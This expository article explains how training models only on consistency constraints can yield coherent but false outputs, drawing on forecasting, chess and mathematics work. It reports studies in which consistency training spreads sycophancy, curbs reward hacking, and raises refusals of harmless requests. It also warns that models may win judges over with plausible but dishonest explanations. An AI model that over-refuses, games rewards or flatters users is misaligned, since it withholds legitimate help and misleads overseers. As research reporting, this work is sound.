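# Coherent fabrication: consistent but false outputs from models trained only on constraints

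## What it means to supervise a model by constraints alone

Coherent fabrication is a failure in which a model gives specific answers that pass every check its trainers apply but are false. It can arise when people train a model without correct answers and reward it when its answers relate to one another in the required way. Supervised learning, the usual method, trains a model to match labels, which are correct answers written by people. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead, but a person or program must still be able to recognise a good answer.

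Both methods are inadequate when a task exceeds what people can do. Nobody can give the correct probability that a government will fall next year, or the exact value of a chess position when the engine being trained already plays better than any grandmaster. But people can still state relations that correct answers must satisfy. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, and rotating a chessboard without pawns by ninety degrees must not change who stands better. A *constraint* is such a relation, among a model's outputs or between its outputs and inputs, that someone can check without knowing the correct answer. Researchers already use these checks to find errors in chess engines and forecasting models. *Constraint-only supervision* uses them as the entire training signal.

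The probability rule, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1, allows many different sets of answers. A model can give 0.9 to "the government falls" and 0.1 to "the government survives", or the reverse, or answer 0.5 to every question. The *solution set* is the collection of all sets of outputs that satisfy every constraint, and its size measures how much freedom the constraints leave. Answering 0.5 throughout is a *degenerate solution* because it satisfies the rule trivially. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p is a *symmetry*, a change to the answers that leaves every constraint satisfied, so a model that got every political question backwards would score as well as one that got them all right.

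### A label is a constraint on one output

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) wrote both labels and constraints as rules of the form "if L, then R". They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). One constraint is that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. A label is a rule in which L is always true and R gives the example's correct answer. Li and colleagues defined a violation rate, the share of examples on which a model breaks some rule, and proved that it equals ordinary classification error when all the rules are labels. They also turned the rules into training losses by replacing true and false with the model's probabilities. For labels, one version of this translation gives cross-entropy, the standard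 loss for training classifiers. Ordinary supervision is therefore the special case in which each constraint applies to one output and allows one value.

The four transitivity rules that Li and colleagues used leave most combinations of verdicts open. Three sentences make three pairs, and three possible verdicts on each pair make 27 combinations. The rules exclude six of them, which leaves 21. If someone who has read the sentences supplies the verdict that P ("John is on a train to Berlin") entails H ("John is traveling to Berlin"), five combinations remain. A second verdict, that H contradicts Z ("John is having lunch in Berlin"), leaves only one, and the model learns without a label that P contradicts Z. The two supplied verdicts are *anchors*, which are correct answers or outside measurements, known independently of the model, that trainers add to the constraints.

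Without anchors, the rules permit a constant answer. A model that labels everything "neutral" breaks none of them because it never satisfies the "if" part. To detect this, Li and colleagues added a second measure that counts only the examples where the "if" part holds. This measure catches the always-neutral model but misses some other constant models. A model that labels everything "entailment" always satisfies both parts of the rule "if P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z."

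Experiments by Li and colleagues show that consistency and accuracy can vary separately. One model had an F-score (a measure of accuracy) of about 90% on a standard test set, but it failed to predict that P contradicts Z in about 46% of the unlabelled triples where its other predictions required it. After training with the constraint losses, a model that had seen 1% of the labels was much more consistent than an unconstrained model that had seen all of them. Li and colleagues always included some labels in training, so their work does not test supervision by constraints alone.

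### The argument for coherent fabrication

1. On most tasks, the solution set contains false sets of answers as well as the true one.
2. The training signal depends only on whether the outputs satisfy the constraints, so it takes the same value on every member of the solution set.
3. When training brings a model into the solution set, something other than the signal therefore decides which member it reaches.
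4. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that this something favours the truth.
5. So a model can earn a perfect score and be wrong, and further training on the same constraints will not correct it.

Step 2 is true almost by definition. Step 1 needs a fresh count for every task, as with the 21 combinations above. Most of the disagreement is over steps 3 and 4. The selecting factor may be *starting bias*, which is what the model tends to output before constraint training. It may be ease of learning, since one blanket rule is easier to learn than a thousand separate answers. Or it may be an incentive, such as a judge who approves some consistent answers more readily than others. The conclusion is only that fabrication can happen, which leaves open how often it does.

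*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives direct evidence for starting bias. Africa and Mani first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in known ways, then applied seven training methods that reward consistency without human-written answers. One method trains a model to process a question with a misleading cue, such as the user's own wrong answer, just as it processes the plain question. Earlier researchers had used it on ordinary models to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. On Africa and Mani's sycophantic models, it raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. They attribute this to how the models answered the plain question before the training. The ordinary models usually answered it honestly, so the training spread honest answers,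 but the sycophantic models often answered even the plain question sycophantically, so the training spread sycophancy.

Africa and Mani's results were mixed, however. The same method reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a scoring rule, in all 20 runs, by 55.2 points on average. They suspect that pressure towards agreement disrupts reward hacking because it is brittle and varied, while sycophancy is a single stable habit. Some of the benefit had little to do with consistency, since fine-tuning models on their own most likely answers, with no scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. The researchers also installed the bad habits on purpose, and nobody knows how well such models represent ones that developed bad habits on their own.

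The argument fails when only one solution satisfies the constraints. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report a case close to this in *Self-CTRL*. They fine-tuned a language model on simulated flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. The training data also stated that chance for half of the coins, but gave only flips for the rest. When asked for the chance of heads on the flips-only coins, the model did worse than a constant guess at the average (an R² of −0.40 against the true values, where 1 is perfect). They then rewarded the model, on forty of these coins, for stating chances that made its own flips likely, and R² rose to 0.60. On ten coins kept out of this training, it reached 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a model trained on the true chances of the other ninety.

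The training succeeded because the reward is highest when the stated chance matches the flips. If the model produces h heads in n flips and states a chance q of heads, its reward is h·log q + (n − h)·log(1 − q), which has a single peak at q = h/n. Pres and colleagues also updated only the stated chances, so the flips, which the model had learned from data on each coin, stayed roughly the same and gave the stated chances a target to match.

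Suppose trainers let the flips change as well. If p is the chance of heads in the model's flips and q is the chance it states, the expected reward per flip is −H(p) − KL(p‖q), where H(p) measures how unpredictable the flips are and KL(p‖q) measures how far q is from p. Both quantities are at least zero, so a model that always flips heads and reports a chance of 1 gets the best possible score, whatever the coin. Pres and colleagues did not train that version, but the formula shows that their result depended heavily on what they held fixed.

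The argument can also fail if the model starts close to the truth, because training then needs to change it only slightly to reach the true solution among those that satisfy the constraints. Some researchers hope that truth is the easiest way for a model to stay consistent, because a model that already represents the facts can reuse them, while a false story is harder to keep consistent. That is a claim about how models learn, and the constraints themselves give no reason to believe it.

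### Why agreement is evidence at all

Coherence still has some value. Philosophers have long studied that value under the name of coherentism, the view that a belief is justified when it fits into a coherent system of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists two standard objections. First, coherence is internal to the system, so it is unclear why it should be evidence about the world outside. Second, for each coherent system there are conceivably others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it, which is the same point as step 1 of the argument above. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, much as an engineer adds an anchor.

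The best argument for treating coherence as evidence of truth comes from witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can be highly probable, because there are many false stories they could have told and they would be unlikely to choose the same one. He compared their agreement to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row. Lewis insisted that each witness must have some credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that independence is enough.

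Lewis was right if the dispute is put into probabilities in the usual way. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two witnesses' reports of it. Suppose the reports are independent given whether A is true, and neither report alone changes the probability of A. By Bayes's theorem, each report is then equally likely whether A is true or false. Because the reports are independent, we can multiply their probabilities, so the pair is also equally likely either way. Therefore P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), and the witnesses' agreement gives no support to A.

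BonJour has defenders. Michael Huemer, who gave an early version of the proof, later rejected its definitions of both independence and a worthless report. William Roche suggests that by a witness without credibility, BonJour meant one whose report leaves the claim 50% likely to be true. Such a witness can still be quite informative. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, each initially 10% likely to be guilty, where a witness who is right half the time is a good one. If two such witnesses independently name Smith, and wrong reports are spread evenly over the other nine suspects, Smith is 90% likely to be guilty. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* offers coherentists a better reply. They can grant that individual sources have some credibility while still denying that any belief is justified without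 support from other beliefs. This preserves coherentism but concedes Lewis's point about evidence.

Even with independent and credible sources, a more coherent story is not always more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that for some pairs of stories, each made of three claims, the reliability of the sources determines which story is more likely to be true. Whichever story a measure of coherence ranks higher, it is the less likely one at some level of reliability. Erik Olsson proved a related result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for two witnesses who make the same report: no measure of coherence that varies at all in that case can guarantee that more coherence brings a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. These theorems still allow more coherence to bring a higher probability in most cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,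 computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that it did for almost all the established measures.

Incoherence is stronger evidence of error than coherence is of truth. If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, no matter how unreliable the model is or how it produced them. Constraints are therefore good tests of a model's answers even where training on them may not make those answers true.

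### Two samples from one model

The conditions on witnesses also apply to a common way of using language models, which is to ask the same question twice and trust the answer more if it comes back the same. Suppose a question has one right answer and twelve wrong ones, and each sample gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each wrong answer with probability 0.05. Two independent samples are both right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 12 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.03. So they agree 19% of the time, and when they do, they are right with probability 0.16/0.19, or about 84%. An answer that both samples give is therefore more than twice as likely to be right as the answer from a single sample, and checking for agreement doesn't require knowing the right answer.

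The gain disappears if the second sample merely copies the first. Partial copying does a surprising amount of damage.

| How the second sample arises | The two agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with errors spread over 12 answers | 19% | 84% |
| It copies the first 10% of the time | 27% | 68% |
| It copies the first half the time | 60% | 47% |
| It always copies the first | 100% | 40% |
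| Independently, but every error is the same wrong answer | 52% | 31% |

In the last row, no sample copies another, but the model makes one particular mistake more often than the rest, so agreement between samples is a sign of error. Lewis's credibility condition also has a counterpart here. If each sample were right only 1 time in 13, the rate for pure guessing, two agreeing samples would also be right only 1 time in 13.

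Training a model to agree with itself changes the probabilities on which this inference relies. Two independent samples agree with probability A, the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. A language model computes each probability from a raw score, and raising the score of answer i changes A at the rate 2pᵢ(pᵢ − A), where pᵢ is the probability of that answer. Training to increase A therefore strengthens the answers whose probability exceeds A and weakens the rest. In the example, A is 0.19, the right answer has probability 0.40, and each wrong answer has probability 0.05, so training pushes the model towards the right answer until it gives no other.

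If the right answer still starts at 0.40, but a popular misconception starts at 0.50 and the remaining 0.10 is spread over the other eleven answers, A is about 0.41. The right answer is now just below A, so training drives it out. The model starts out right 40% of the time in both cases, but it ends up always right in the first and always wrong in the second.

Suppose a model's most likely answer is right on 40% of a set of questions. After training, two samples agree on every question and are right on 40%, which matches the table's row for a sample that always copies. Agreement was good evidence of correctness before training, but once the samples always agree, it no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote of its own samples carries the same risk.

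### The case for training on consistency anyway

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for such training in "Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency", a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They object that standard training scores each response separately, while some faults exist only between responses. Their leading example is sycophancy. Each flattering answer may look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares the different answers a model gives to the same question after being told different opinions.

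They propose an objective that takes related inputs x₁, …, xₙ, samples an output yᵢ for each, and scores the whole group with a function φ. In many of their cases φ is 0 if the group is consistent and −1 if it is not. Training then maximises the expected value of φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ). Different choices of φ cover paraphrases that should get the same answer, a new fact that should change a model's other beliefs, and a model's description of its own behaviour. They argue that this is practical because judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing consistent responses. They add that consistency training does not have to teach new behaviour, since it narrows down behaviour the model can already produce. They mean this to be reassuring, but it is also a reason to worry about starting bias.

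Pres and colleagues conclude that self-consistency training "should not operate in isolation" because it has degenerate fixed points, such as a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent trivial solutions, they would combine φ with an ordinary loss on correct answers or external rewards, or apply it afterwards with a penalty that keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. By assumption, correct answers are unavailable for the tasks that motivate the use of constraints, so the benefit of training on them must carry over from easier questions. The penalty needs no correct answers, but it preserves the model's starting errors along with the rest of its behaviour.

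Their *Self-CTRL* experiments gave the warning some support. In one, a model had to state rules for how it handles sensitive requests and then follow them. With naive training, the model often reported following the principle "be safe" everywhere, which may have been accurate but didn't help anyone predict when it would refuse. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is also consistent. Pres and colleagues responded with a more structured question, a jury of model judges with opposed ethical outlooks (a vague rule tends to split them), a reward that discouraged needless refusals, and continued training on ordinary instructions. These measures largely worked. When they trained the stated rules, an outside model's accuracy at predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour instead, refusals of harmless requests still rose from 1% to 10%.

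All of those measures work against emptiness by making a model's rules specific and its conduct predictable from them, but a specific rule can still be a bad one. In an appendix to the position paper, Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not by themselves guarantee honesty. They single out human judges as a weak point because people are easily won over by explanations that merely sound plausible. Such judges create the incentive in step 3 of the argument by rewarding the most persuasive of the consistent stories.

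## Forecasts that obey the probability rules and are wrong

Forecasting is a good place to study constraints because the correct answers become known only later, when the questions resolve. People can then check whether the forecasts that were consistent with each other were also accurate.

### Checks on answers that nobody can mark

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used constraints to look for mistakes in chess engines and in language models that made forecasts and legal decisions. A broken constraint shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

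The main chess engine tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays at a superhuman level and rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). The rating should stay the same after rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights, or after swapping the two sides' positions. For a given player, it should also stay the same after the only legal move or the move Leela recommends. Leela usually passed these tests. Rotating or reflecting 200,000 randomly generated boards changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Swapping the sides changed it by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from a database of games. But some of the rare failures were severe, and a search program that generated new positions from ones with inconsistent ratings found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

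The language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Relation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
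| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse partly because its score is a square root, so a gap of only 0.04 between the two products counts as strong.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them (5%), it denied bail but then approved it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the rate was low because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple and therefore consistent rule. They add that such a rule need not be legally correct. A model that denied bail to everyone would never make this error, just as an engine that rated every chess position 0 would pass all four chess tests. The researchers designed the checks so that every violation is a real mistake, but they warn that finding no violations does not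 show that a model makes no mistakes.

They also tried to repair the forecasts with better prompts. When they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But strong violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the results on Bayes' rule did not improve. Trainers can only use a finite list of relations, so it matters that the improvement on negation did not carry over to the other two.

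### Putting a price on inconsistency

These scores had no common unit, and they ignored how much a gap matters. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation scored the same as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. But a rise from 1% to 11% multiplies the odds of an event by about twelve, while a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore measured inconsistency by the money someone could make from it, and applied the measure to ten relations.

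| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) when A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most P(A) + P(B) |
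| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

The method treats each forecast as a price in a market. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. When the forecasts are inconsistent, she can choose new prices that earn money in every possible outcome. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit she can guarantee.

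Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. The trader moves both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, she loses 0.232 on the first question and gains 0.327 on the second. If it doesn't, she gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. She makes 0.095 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. A trader can make about that much when a forecaster gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

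They compared this metric with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Across forecasters built from eight language models, those with larger violations tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlation was highest for the Cond check, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the Negation check, it was 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models with more consistent negations tended to be less accurate.

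Some of this correlation reflects general ability, since a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The Cond check was a better guide to accuracy than MMLU, but with so few forecasters and ten checks to choose from, the best check's correlation is probably overestimated.

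A correlation among models that nobody trained for consistency does not show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program writes a related question, asks GPT-4o-mini to forecast both, finds the trader's best prices and returns the new price for the original question. They repeated the adjustment up to four times.

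| Check used for the adjustment, four rounds | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | n/a | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

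Each adjustment reduced violations of its own check. Adjusting for negation increased violations of several other checks and more than doubled those of Cond. Accuracy got worse in both versions that used negation and slightly better in the two that did not. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy and warn that a model trained on the metric could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better.

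### Two forecasters who pass every check

An adjustment can make forecasts consistent without making them more accurate, because the rules permit many different forecasts. Suppose two forecasters answer four questions about two events, A and B.

| | P(A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | P(A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Fabricating forecaster | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

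Both rows satisfy AndOr, since 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.10 + 0.80 and 0.10 + 0.90 = 0.05 + 0.95, and both stay within the And and Or limits. If the forecasters calculate their conditional probabilities from these numbers, they also pass the conditional checks. P(B given A) is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14, for the honest forecaster and 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, for the fabricating one. No trader can guarantee a profit against either forecaster.

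Suppose that A happens and B does not. The honest forecaster's Brier score on those two questions is (0.3² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.065. The fabricating forecaster's is (0.9² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.81, more than three times worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. If B had happened without A, the fabricated forecasts would have scored 0.01 and the honest ones 0.565. Both sets are consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either one before the outcome is known.

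Two events, A and B, divide the future into four cases: both happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither happens. The probabilities of these cases determine the answer to every probability question about A and B, and because they sum to 1, any three determine the fourth. The honest forecaster assigns the four cases probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.20, and the fabricating forecaster assigns 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05. Any other four non-negative numbers that sum to 1 would also pass the checks, so the solution set is a solid tetrahedron in which each corner represents certainty about one of the four cases.

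With n logically independent events, meaning that any combination of them can happen, there are 2ⁿ cases. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so 2ⁿ − 1 of them are free. That is 1,023 for ten events and more than a million for twenty. If the model forecasts only the n events and no combinations of them, any list of n probabilities is consistent, because one can always treat the events as statistically independent and multiply to get a probability for each case. The solution set is the whole cube [0,1]ⁿ.

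### What coherence guarantees

Probability theorists call a set of forecasts *coherent* if some probability distribution could have produced it. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) recounts that Bruno de Finetti described coherence in two ways in 1974. One is that no set of fair bets makes the forecaster lose whatever happens, which is the idea behind the arbitrage metric. The other is that no rival set of forecasts gets a better Brier score whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the second idea from the Brier score to every continuous *proper scoring rule*, a rule under which forecasters expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. They proved two things:

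- For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome.
- No other set of forecasts scores at least as well as a coherent set in every possible outcome.

The proof is easiest to picture with the Brier score. Each possible outcome is a point with one coordinate, 0 or 1, for each question. A set of forecasts is also a point, and its total penalty is its squared distance from the point for what actually happens. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, so they form a solid shape without dents, such as the tetrahedron above. Moving from a point outside the shape to the nearest point in it, called projection, shortens the distance to every point in the shape, including every possible outcome. Whatever happens, the total penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved. If the forecasts are already in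 the shape, no move brings them closer to every possible outcome.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates projection with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection replaces them with the nearest coherent forecast, which is 45% for both.

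| What happens | Total penalty at (0.40, 0.50) | Total penalty at (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| The candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by less than 1% or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The projected forecasts do better in every row, but the guarantee covers only the total. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and projection made it worse. This may explain how ArbitrageForecaster lost accuracy. The trader is guaranteed a profit on the original question and its companion combined, but the program returns only the new forecast for the original question.

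The guaranteed gain is also small when the inconsistency is small. For an event at 0.5 and its negation at 0.6, projection improves the average Brier score by 0.0025, whereas the scores of the honest and fabricating forecasters above differed by 0.745. Projection does not change the fabricating forecaster's answers, because they are already coherent. It moves an incoherent forecaster's answers to the nearest point in the solution set, so the result depends on that forecaster's starting bias.

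### More questions, outcomes and market prices

Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. By the table above, it also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. They expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world would find it hard to pass a wide variety of checks. That is plausible and a good reason to use many checks against degenerate solutions. But the fabricating forecaster's four probabilities also form a consistent picture of the world, and it is false. Further questions about A and B cannot reveal that it is false, and a question about a third event raises the number of free probabilities from three to seven.

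In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) divided a stock's possible return on the next day into four ranges and asked 15 models for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 events in all. They computed the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting on all the answers together. This profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, and adding events can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would affect their accuracy.) Even so, Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will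 rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, no matter how many events they add.

Resolved outcomes distinguish the two forecasters. The honest forecaster gave probability 0.60 to the case where A happens and B does not, and the fabricating one gave it 0.05, so if that case occurs, it favours the honest one by 12 to 1. An outcome can also constrain open forecasts. Once A has happened, a forecaster who stands by the earlier conditional probabilities must put B at 0.14 in the honest case and 0.5 in the fabricated one. But a forecaster that treats the two events as independent will leave its forecast for B unchanged after learning about A, whether or not that forecast is right.

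Questions about distant events have no outcomes yet. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Until the questions resolve, they can measure only consistency, and after that they can serve as a held-out test of accuracy.

Prediction markets can supply an anchor sooner. If markets price A at 0.70 and B at 0.20 and the forecaster must match them, the fabricated forecasts are ruled out, and only P(A and B) is left to choose, between 0 and 0.20. A market on "A and B" would fix that too. But a full forecast for ten events takes 1,023 numbers, and one price per event leaves 1,013 of them free. Market prices are also only estimates, so a forecaster trained to match them will copy the market's mistakes.

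### Training on outcomes and on consistency

Recent work trains forecasters mostly on resolved outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) both reward a model with the negative of its Brier score, so more accurate forecasts get a higher reward. In *FutureWorld*, the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight consecutive days of training on live questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that earlier training on outcomes improved Brier scores by 5–10%, and warns that after enough training, models can drift towards forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

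Training on outcomes does not prevent every evasive answer either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only by a Brier score on open-ended questions answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. The choice of scoring rule can also matter. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares copies of the same model trained with five proper scoring rules. All five rules reward honest probabilities in theory, but the trained models differed in accuracy and in how well their stated probabilities matched how often events occurred.

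Other researchers propose training on coherence itself. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty for incoherence that doesn't require correct answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) would train a language model against an opponent that looks for guaranteed profits, and criticises earlier methods for lacking a safeguard against collapse into degenerate answers.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model on outcomes and consistency together, which makes it possible to see what each contributes. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each question, another model wrote related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of broader and narrower versions. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts in the group along with GPT-5.1's reasoning and produced a new forecast for each question. Its training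 loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score on resolved questions, a penalty for inconsistency and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. They tested the trained model on 1,587 questions published after Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's release.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that alternatives sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
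| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection onto the coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The inconsistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate, since the difference in Brier score between the first two rows is well within chance. The model without GPT-5.1's reasoning became almost as consistent as the full one but gained much less accuracy. When GPT-5.1 was told only to reconcile its forecasts, it made them perfectly consistent but less accurate. All the trained versions used resolved outcomes, so Yuan and colleagues did not test consistency training alone. In the second row, though, training on outcomes halved the violations without any penalty for them. This is expected if the model was moving towards the true probabilities, which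 are always coherent.

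## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Forecasting models can learn from resolved outcomes, but several groups have trained language models on mathematics problems without using any correct answers. They reward a model when its samples agree with each other.

The idea comes from majority voting, which keeps the most common of many answers to the same question. On mathematics problems, a model's wrong answers often vary enough for agreement to be good evidence that an answer is right. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the most common of 32 answers was right more often than a single answer on three competition tests. When the most common answer is more accurate than a typical one, training the model to give it should improve the model.

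### The majority-vote reward

The constraint is that all of the model's samples for a question must give the same answer. For each question, the trainer draws a group of samples and finds the most common final answer. A sample earns 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. The trainer then subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, so training makes samples above the average more likely and samples below it less likely.

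If 7 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right answer, and the other 3 each give a different wrong answer, the average reward is 7/16, or 0.4375.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote, less the average | Reward from the true answer, less the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 7 | +0.5625 | −0.375 |
| Right answer | 6 | −0.4375 | +0.625 |
| Other wrong answers | 3 | −0.4375 | −0.375 |

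On this question, rewarding agreement with the majority vote strengthens the wrong answer and weakens the right one, while rewarding the true answer would do the opposite. A larger vote makes this worse. If the model's true rates are 7/16 for the wrong answer and 6/16 for the right one, the right answer wins a vote of 16 samples about 39% of the time, but a vote of 64 only about 29% of the time. More samples identify the model's most common answer more reliably, and here that answer is wrong.

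No sample can earn more than 1, and every sample earns 1 when all samples for a question agree. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same question therefore gets a perfect score. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 of its problems, so 1,000⁹¹⁹ different sets of answers would get a perfect score. One of these sets is entirely right, and another 1,000 give the same number for every problem. The rest are all the other combinations of answers, since replacing the right answer to a problem with any wrong one doesn't change the reward. Training also stops once the samples agree, because each sample's reward then equals the average and the update is zero.

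### Early gains, then the same answer to every problem

Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models on their own majority answers for a round or two. Shafayat and colleagues instead took a new majority vote from the current model at every training step. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and sampled 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step. They trained separate copies on the AIME problems, on 12,000 problems from a collection called MATH, and on 17,398 problems from DAPO, a harder collection taken mostly from a competition-training website. For comparison, they trained other copies on the true answers with the same algorithm. They measured average accuracy on three held-out competition tests.

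At its best, training on votes roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on the held-out tests, whichever collection the model trained on. On MATH and AIME, it matched training on true answers to within statistical error. On DAPO, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first, but the model trained on votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers finally reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

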